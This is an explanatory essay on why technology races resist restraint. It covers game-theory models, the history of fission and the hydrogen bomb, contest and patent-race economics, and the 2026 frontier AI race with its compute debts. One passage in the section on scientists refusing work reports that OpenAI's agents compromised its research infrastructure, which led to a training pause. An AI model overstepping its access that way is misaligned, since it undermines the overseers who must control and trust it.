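# Why technology races are hard to stop: scientific momentum, profit, market concentration, national security and the case of AI

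## What is a technology race, and what counts as restraint?

A technology race is a contest to develop a technology where the reward depends on being ahead of rivals, so each side's speed pushes the others to go faster. Companies race to patent a drug, states to build a new weapon, and laboratories to publish a discovery. Some races give the public a useful invention sooner, while others leave every participant with a riskier technology than any of them would have chosen alone. Restraint means choosing to develop a technology more slowly or less far than one could, or choosing not to develop it at all.

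Two features separate a race from ordinary competition. The first is that the reward depends on rank. A town's second-best bakery can make a decent living, while the second company to reach a patentable drug may get nothing for years of work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company. The winner need not take everything, as long as second place is worth less than first and third less than second. Coming first can bring a patent, customers who would find switching a nuisance, and early access to scarce chips and staff. But a latecomer can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Companies have little reason to hurry when these advantages outweigh those of coming first, which the paper acknowledges may be the case.

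The other feature is that developers gain speed by giving something up, usually safety. *To regulate or not*, a 2019 paper, models this trade-off in a race for AI supremacy. A developer that follows safety procedures pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1, while one that ignores them avoids that cost and moves at some speed above 1. If that speed is 1.5, the developer that ignores safety does a year of the other's work in eight months.

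Together, these two features make caution hard to sustain. If one company cuts its safety testing, its expected rank rises and its rivals' ranks fall, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not behave this way because regulation, liability and customers have made safety failures too expensive. However, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), whose examples of races include the one for the first Covid-19 vaccines, found that fast and unsafe development can be better for everybody when the risk of disaster is low compared with the speed gained.

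Scholars disagree about whether a race needs a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think it does, noting that countries compete over economic output but there is no "GDP race". Askell and colleagues allow for a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. Both kinds of race create pressure to hurry, but a finish line increases it because the loser cannot catch up later.

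### Four kinds of restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. This excludes temporary measures, which make up much of what people have asked for in AI.

The mildest request is for a slower pace, where work continues but capabilities improve at a lower rate. In AI policy this is called pacing. A pause is a temporary stop to work beyond a stated level, such as the six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 that the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for in March 2023. A ban on one use still allows others, as when a company sells image recognition but will not sell it for police surveillance. Abandonment means giving up the technology. The computer scientist Bill Joy asked for this in 2000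 under the name "relinquishment", and states have done it more often than one might expect. By Maas's count, they undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them.

Some proposals do not fit a single kind of restraint. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to last until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and until the public strongly supports it. This would be a pause that ends when those conditions are met rather than on a set date, and it would amount to abandonment if they were never met.

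Restraint depends as much on who holds back as on how they do it. Scientists can refuse to join a project, keep a result to themselves or agree to suspend a line of experiments, as molecular biologists did with some gene-splicing work in 1974. They cannot, however, stop an employer from hiring someone else. A firm can exercise all four kinds of restraint internally, but it cannot bind its competitors, and competition law limits what it may agree with them. A state can bind every firm on its territory, but it can bind other states only by treaty or threat. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. Competition in one race can easily undo restraint in another.

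### Three games

Whether rivals can hold back together depends on what each outcome is worth to them. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, can show this with two rivals, A and B. Each decides whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's decision, and they play only once (repeated play changes the reasoning). Each outcome is worth 5, 3, 1 or 0 to a player. In the tables, A's value comes before the comma and B's comes after it.

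In each table, we look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, illustrate the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it need not be the outcome everyone likes best.

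In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best result and holding back alone the worst.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. The only equilibrium is therefore a race in which each gets 1, although both would get 3 if they held back. Trust does not help, because a player who is sure the other will hold back gains 2 by racing, compared with 1 if the other races. Enforcement does help, because a penalty of more than 2 for racing makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does.

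The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Some authors call it a trust dilemma. In a race of this kind, every side does best when all hold back.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A does better to hold back too (5 against 3). If B races, A does better to race (1 against 0). So there are two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race, and both players prefer joint restraint. Each would race only for fear that the other will, whether out of ignorance or the same fear. With these numbers, A should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one in three. The remedy is assurance, through inspections, open records or anything else that lets each side see what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude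 in *The Manhattan Trap* that such checks need not be perfect. The checks have to raise each side's confidence that the other will hold back above a threshold, which drops as joint restraint becomes more valuable compared with a joint race.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The one difference from the prisoner's dilemma is that the worst outcome for each side is for both to race, worse than giving way while the other races.

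| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. There are therefore two stable outcomes in which one side races and the other gives way, and each side prefers the one in which it races. An example is a market with room for only one product, where two would both lose money. There is also an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random and races two times in three, so both race in four cases out of nine.

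Assurance backfires in this game because A should race once it is more than one-third confident that B will hold back. Askell and colleagues make the general point that more trust means less cooperation in games of this type. Each side also has a reason to commit to racing early and in public, so that the other has to hold back, but if both commit, they crash. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance who gives way. Taking turns would give each side an average payoff of 3, the same as joint restraint, and neither would gain by breaking the arrangement in any given round.

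Weak enforcement can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. A fine of 1.5 on each racer still leaves racing alone better than joint restraint, at 3.5 against 3, but it makes a joint race worse for each side than holding back while the other races.

### The case of AI

The main companies in the present race are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. To train a model, a developer feeds it enormous amounts of data while a computer adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model performs well. The developer then tests the model, sells access to it and starts on the next one. Many of these companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable humans across practically all mental work, and some aim to build superintelligence, which would go beyond AGI.

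The main input in AI is compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which specialised chips supply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how developers have steadily improved performance for over a decade by using more data and compute. Developers can therefore buy faster progress fairly directly, which is not true of every science.

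In late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest publicly available AI models. China is the other leading country. Its developers are some months behind, but they make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open weights matter for restraint because a developer cannot take them back after publishing them, even if it or its government later wants to.

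Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in AI coding agents' work for AI engineers. If the loop becomes strong, a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up, and rewards would depend far more on rank than in most industries. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which are harder to speed up.

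Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what a company would do if its rivals had stopped and it could continue unnoticed. It would continue in a prisoner's dilemma but stop in a stag hunt. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would make the race a stag hunt. But players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so they could honestly have given the same answers.

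Much of the academic dispute is about the payoffs in the table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise its payoffs. They lower the payoff when both sides race, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and then the payoff for racing alone, because a lead may not bring domination. They also raise the payoff for joint restraint, because cooperation has benefits of its own. These changes produce the stag hunt shown above, but someone who rejects them is left with the prisoner's dilemma.

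*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, calculates the level of risk at which an AI race changes from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by building even if its rival stops, to a stag hunt, where each side prefers to stop if its rival does. Let W be the value of winning the race safely, D the harm to everyone from a disaster, and p the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds, nobody gains or loses. Building alone has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pD, which is above zero only while p is below W/(W + D). If a disaster is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once p rises above 10%. The harm of losing to a rival isn't in the formula, but it still matters because the worse it is to be left behind, the more assurance each side needs before it will stop.

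The calculation assumes that both sides agree on how large the danger is. Suppose instead that A thinks the risk is small and has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, while B thinks it is large and has those of the stag hunt. A races whatever B does. B would gladly stop if A did, but because A races, B does better to race too. In this case, a race starts even though only one side thinks the risk is small.

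Four drivers push developers to move quickly. The first is scientific momentum, since researchers learn from each result what to try next, and those who have doubts expect somebody else to try it anyway. The second is profit, since customers and investors reward whoever has the best model now. The third is market concentration, which leaves each of the few leading companies watching the others and fearing for its place, although a small group is also easier to bring together for talks. The fourth is national security, since governments fear a rival's progress and treat it as a threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds both Republicans and Democrats convinced that the United States must not lose to China.

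## Why does research continue when its own scientists have doubts?

In early September 2026, OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its own research. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that same weekend that the acceleration was creating new dangers. He called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. OpenAI still went on trying to build an automated AI researcher. Profit and rivalry partly explain this, but research also gains momentum from the way scientists earn credit, share results and organise their work.

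### What keeps research going

Scientists get credit for being first. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this reward system drove scientific change and, according to *Merton's sociology of science* (2009), blamed its emphasis on being first for recurring disputes, plagiarism and fraud in science. Scientists who are cautious about publishing also risk losing that credit. Charles Darwin worked on his theory of natural selection for about twenty years without publishing it. When Alfred Russel Wallace sent him the same idea in June 1858, Darwin's friends had both men's work read in public within two weeks.

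Wallace's letter also illustrates Merton's other point, that holding back may achieve little. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. In a 1961 passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he went further and called all discoveries "in principle multiples", including those that only one person made. That claim is hard to test, because Merton could say of any lone discoverer that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. But the weaker claim is enough to discourage restraint. If ten laboratories could each make a discovery, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do so is only 35%.

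Even so, an inevitable discovery can be delayed, and in wartime a year can matter a great deal. Merton's conditions also include scientists' attention, which funders can direct elsewhere.

Publication adds to the momentum because each result makes the next one easier to achieve. Other laboratories learn from a paper that an effect exists and how to look for it, and the researchers who published it cannot take that knowledge back. Large projects acquire buildings, specialists and managers, and the specialists and managers look for a new purpose when the old one disappears. Some problems are also so attractive that scientists want to see the solution work before they ask whether anyone should have it.

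### Fission, 1939–40

In Berlin in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly a bomb. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might keep such results secret.

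The historian Spencer Weart described what happened next in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). Joliot-Curie's team detected the extra neutrons and published in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had also found them, in separate experiments at Columbia University. They held back their papers, Fermi reluctantly, while colleagues tried to persuade other physicists to do the same. Joliot-Curie cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already heard about related work. The Columbia physicists then released their papers, and on 22 April the Paris team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, higher than the true figure of about 2.5. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

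Szilard's plan needed every capable group to agree, so a single refusal ended it. Joliot-Curie's team wanted credit and believed in open science, but it also had good reason to doubt that everyone else would stay quiet. In a stag hunt, that doubt is enough to make a player race.

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret in 1940, after war had made the danger clear. When two Californian physicists published their discovery of element 93 that June, British scientists protested, and the American physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which journals sent sensitive papers. Journals recorded the date they received a paper and printed it after the war, so scientists could keep quiet without losing credit for being first, which removed one of the main obstacles to restraint. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted their first plutonium results in early 1941 and published them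 in 1946. However, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

### Rotblat and the bomb that Germany was not building

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 because he believed only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

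In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat described why his colleagues stayed. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

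Momentum was therefore only part of the reason the Manhattan Project continued. The war in the Pacific gave it another purpose, and officials who had secretly spent some two billion dollars wanted a result to show for it. But Rotblat's experience shows how little one refusal can do inside a large organisation. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his decision could not prompt them to reconsider. Szilard collected 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan before the country had been offered clear terms of surrender. He dated the final version 17 July 1945, the day after the first successful test.

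### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, chaired a meeting of the scientific committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission to consider whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no obvious upper limit on its power. All eight members present opposed the effort. Six wrote that the United States should never produce such a weapon, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

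In early 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. He explained why at the 1954 hearing after which he lost his security clearance. He said the 1949 programme had been "a tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so it was also possible to argue that the bomb was undesirable, but the 1951 design was "technically so sweet" that it ended the argument. The United States tested a device based on it in November 1952.

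Oppenheimer's explanation suggests that an objection is easily abandoned when it depends on the belief that a technology will not work. But the committee's moral case did not depend on that belief, since it had written in 1949 that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. Oppenheimer was also defending his loyalty when he testified, and the Korean War had changed the politics since 1949. Truman gave his order a year before anyone had the design Oppenheimer called "technically sweet", so the design's appeal can help explain why the scientists stopped resisting, but not why the government went ahead.

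### Does technology carry itself along?

The historian Thomas Hughes introduced the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article about German chemistry. Before and during the First World War, the company BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen at very high pressure. When wartime demand ended, it had expensive plant and engineers who knew the process. They turned to making methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s BASF's successor, IG Farben, had invested so much in synthetic petrol that it could not easily give it up, although natural oil had become far cheaper. In December 1933 it signed an agreement in which the Nazi government guaranteed a price and a market for the petrol.

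Hughes thought that people could control technology. He argued that society shapes a technological system quite easily while it is young, but that as the system builds up skills, machines and bureaucracy, it increasingly shapes society. A government that wants to restrain a technology should therefore act early. Later, it has to find other work for the people and equipment, or pay the people to stop.

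The sociologist Donald MacKenzie questioned the idea that technology follows a natural path in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of missile guidance. Nuclear missiles became steadily more accurate over several decades, but MacKenzie found that this took constant work. Engineers had to persuade the armed services that they needed greater accuracy, and parts of the US Air Force wanted it because they hoped to hit Soviet missile silos. Airlines used related navigation devices but wanted them to be cheap and reliable, so the accuracy of civilian models levelled off. People also invested in the next improvement because they expected it, and their investment then made it happen.

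MacKenzie argues that even a mature technology will stall if its backers withdraw money or lose faith. He and Graham Spinardi later argued that countries could partly lose the ability to design nuclear weapons, because much of it consists of know-how that people pass on by working together. His view is more hopeful than Hughes's, but somebody has to persuade the backers to stop, and in a race each of them is watching a rival. The two accounts are compatible on the main point, since IG Farben's engineers had momentum in 1933 but needed the state's guarantee to keep it.

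### Momentum in AI research

AI developers can forecast some of their returns, which the physicists of 1939 could not. A language model first learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that this loss falls smoothly as developers add compute. They estimated that ten times as much compute lowered it by about 11%. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is much harder to predict what a lower loss will mean for jobs or safety.

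This curve illustrates MacKenzie's point about belief. Investors pay for the next tenfold increase because the last one worked, and the curve would stop if they stopped paying. A predictable curve could also make restraint easier, since companies could set a limit on it in advance, as Pachocki has proposed.

New methods also spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights for a comparable model and a method for training it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to this kind of training. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can pass on abilities even when nobody publishes the method.

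Companies now keep more of their methods private, but they can do so without slowing their own research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information may slow Anthropic's rivals, but it does not slow Anthropic, and it makes the danger harder for outsiders to judge.

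### AI that does AI research

By September 2026 OpenAI believed it had an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that people still set priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Two months later, a sequel subtitled *The jagged frontier* estimated how often OpenAI's agents finished research tasks without human help.

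| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better delegation rather than better agents.

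Success on tasks is also a poor guide to the speed of research overall. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" here means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision. If that 26% of the work took no time and people did the rest one step after another at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). A larger gain requires AI to help with the remaining work or let researchers try more ideas at once.

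METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. However, the estimated rate falls to 1.4 times if the comparison includes other laboratories' models, and METR had no control group. A new training method can also produce a similar jump, as with the earlier doubling reported by Epoch AI.

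Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in its October 2026 safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon*, although it had automated some parts. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if he meant that AI now helps with much of the work, because that help may not make the whole process measurably faster. The October finding deserves more weight as a measurement because it came from a formal risk assessment, while he was speaking about a run of successful products, but it is also older than his statement.

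Together, these figures make it likely that AI is already speeding up research at some laboratories, though nobody yet knows by how much. Companies may also be late to notice the speedup. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

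### Can scientists still refuse?

Scientists who refuse to work have influence only if the work is hard to do without them. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. In a survey it published in November, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but if that answer is right, a walkout by two in five researchers would hurt a team no more than losing its agents.

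Researchers who leave may also take less knowledge with them. OpenAI's agents are good at repairing its research infrastructure, and one team no longer holds office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that weapons know-how could fade because it depended on the people who had it. This is less true of knowledge that a company's agents can reproduce.

For now, some researchers may have gained influence. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and people still choose which ideas to pursue. If a few of them refused, much automated work might have to wait. But interviews in OpenAI's November study suggest this may not last. Researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that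 people would keep their edge in ideas. An appeal to government, like the one more than 1,100 AI company employees made in July 2026, depends less on researchers being irreplaceable.

A laboratory's managers can stop work. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks that summer, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted Astra again because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% over the following week. But researchers used more computing power on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Scientists who refused to work on a single model could expect its computing power to move to other models in much the same way.

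## How do profits turn competition into a race?

The managers who can stop a laboratory's work also have to pay for it. Their money comes from customers and investors, and whatever one company spends to attract them lowers its rivals' chances of doing the same. Economists study this with contest models, in which several players spend money to win a prize and the losers don't recover what they spent.

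### A prize worth 100

The economist Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980. In it, n firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a firm spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected profit is

Vx/(x + Y) − x

The firm keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when VY/(x + Y)² = 1. If all the firms are alike, they spend the same amount, so Y = (n − 1)x. In equilibrium each therefore spends

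x = V(n − 1)/n²

With a prize of 100, the results are as follows.

| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As more firms compete, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but their combined spending rises towards the full value of the prize.

Most of this spending cancels out. If both firms spent only 10, each would still win half the time and would expect a profit of 40 instead of 25. But if one firm spends 10, the other does best by spending about 22, which raises its own expected profit to 47 and cuts its rival's to 22. Firms that agree to spend less therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. A smaller prize would weaken the incentive to spend, which is the idea behind the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to share any enormous profit.

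Some economists suspected that firms might together spend more than the prize was worth if a small lead in spending greatly improved the odds. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) proved in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* that this cannot happen on average in any equilibrium, since a firm that expected to lose money would stay out. People in experiments routinely spend more than the model predicts. Dickson et al. suggest that this is because the stakes are small, and that people compete less hard for a large prize because extra money matters less to them once they are rich. This explanation fits individuals better than companies, whose many shareholders each receive a small part of the winnings.

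### Patent races

Tullock's model leaves out time, but in a patent race, spending also brings the invention sooner, which may be good for the public. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, studied firms that fix their research budgets at the start and compete for a reward that only the first will receive. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) explains that when more firms enter Loury's race, each does less research, but together they do more and the invention tends to arrive earlier. If firms keep entering until no profit is left, each ends up working on too small a scale to be efficient. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analysed a similar race in 1980, but in their model the market could have either too many laboratories or too few.

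Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption so that firms pay for research as they go and stop when one of them wins. With this change, each firm works faster when it has more rivals, because a firm that wins today gives up only the chance of winning later, and each new rival makes that chance worth less.

The effect can be large. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 1, and the interest rate is 10% a year. Each firm's effort is its expected rate of success per year, and its yearly cost is half the square of that effort. The firms then take just under nine months, on average, to produce the invention. If they agreed on the pace that was best for both, they would take about 22 months, and each would expect about 20% more profit. Customers might still prefer the race if the invention is worth more to them than the winner can charge, as with a vaccine.

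In these models, each firm chooses its effort once. Christopher Harris and John Vickers let firms respond to each other's progress, and found that a follower gives up once the leader is far enough ahead. The lead required depends on how efficient and patient each firm is and how much it values the prize. An established firm may value it more because it has a monopoly to protect. Vickers then added luck to the model. The follower no longer gave up entirely, but both firms eased off once one had a clear lead. They tried hardest when they were level and close to the finish.

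AI companies are in a similar position. The leading developers are close together, and several think they are close to AI that can improve itself. A company with a long lead could be more cautious, but nobody in AI can be sure how long a lead is or where the finish line is.

### Harm that falls on other people

In all these calculations, the firm ignores the harm it may do to outsiders. The law usually corrects this by making the firm pay for that harm. If a carmaker sells faulty brakes, the victims sue, and the carmaker's insurer raises premiums or insists on better brakes. The carmaker therefore has a reason to be careful before anyone is hurt.

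A company can profit from risking a catastrophe because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $20 billion by skipping a safety test, but doing so adds a 1% chance of a disaster that causes $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, fifty times the gain. But the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion, 1% of its value, so skipping the test is profitable.

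Insurance cannot close a gap of this size. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but lawsuits could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

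The people who run an AI company would suffer in such a disaster too, which should make them more careful than the arithmetic implies. But if they expect a rival to run the same risk anyway, holding back does little to protect them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. This lets its directors forgo some profit, but it places no duty on competitors.

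### What AI companies have promised to pay

The sums at stake in AI are very large. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, reports that the European Central Bank (ECB) cites forecasts of about $5.5 trillion in capital spending by America's biggest technology firms by 2030. The ECB found that free cash flow, the cash left after a company pays for its operations and investments, turned negative in 2026 at most of the large American cloud providers. These providers are increasingly borrowing to fill the gap, and some of the debt does not appear on their balance sheets.

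*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer, had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, 1,300% more than a year earlier. To stay in the race, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving its existing models to customers.

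A developer has to order computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) recounts how Dario Amodei described this dilemma in December 2025. If Anthropic orders too little, its customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. He said the company planned for a scenario in which demand grew unusually slowly. Even so, by November it had promised to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, with half of it due before the end of 2030.

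Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the year from the end of September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its revenue therefore has to grow just to match these payments, before it pays its staff or any other bills. The company has plenty of cash for now, with $131 billion before the share sale, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But it wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

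### The price of delay

Future bills can give a company a reason to hurry, but money it has already spent does not, because it cannot get that money back either way. Anthropic must pay for much of its computing even if it doesn't use it, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Its payments in the coming year average about $17 billion per 90 days. If it held back a new model for 90 days, it could still use the chips to run older models or do safety research, so it would not lose the whole sum. But it would have to keep paying while a rival's newer model drew its customers away.

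Investors add to the pressure. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in September 2026 after the heads of the leading laboratories called for a slowdown. He thinks the prospect of stock market listings gave Anthropic and OpenAI a strong incentive not to act on their warnings. Sam Altman did say that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. But Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and ended the first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

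The new shareholders cannot easily order Anthropic to speed up, because its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and an independent trust elects most of the board. But the share price still affects how cheaply the company can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself.

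### Does scarcer money slow the race?

AI shares fell repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. On 30 October, company results revived doubts that spending on AI would pay off, and the Nasdaq was down 3.5% that afternoon (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports*). A week later, the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq then lost 10% in the week of Anthropic's listing, the index's steepest weekly fall since 2020. By 1 December, the S&P 500 had given up its gains for the year (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*).

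In Tullock's model, the effect of such a fall depends on whether it reduces the prize or the number of firms. If investors decide that the prize is worth 80 instead of 100, two firms will spend 20 each instead of 25, and the race slows. If more expensive financing instead forces three of five firms out, total spending drops from 80 to 50, but each remaining firm spends 25 instead of 16. In AI, that would mean less development overall but more effort from each remaining company.

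Debt can make a company more reckless. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a hasty release that could save it. Safety work that brings in no revenue this quarter is also easy to cut.

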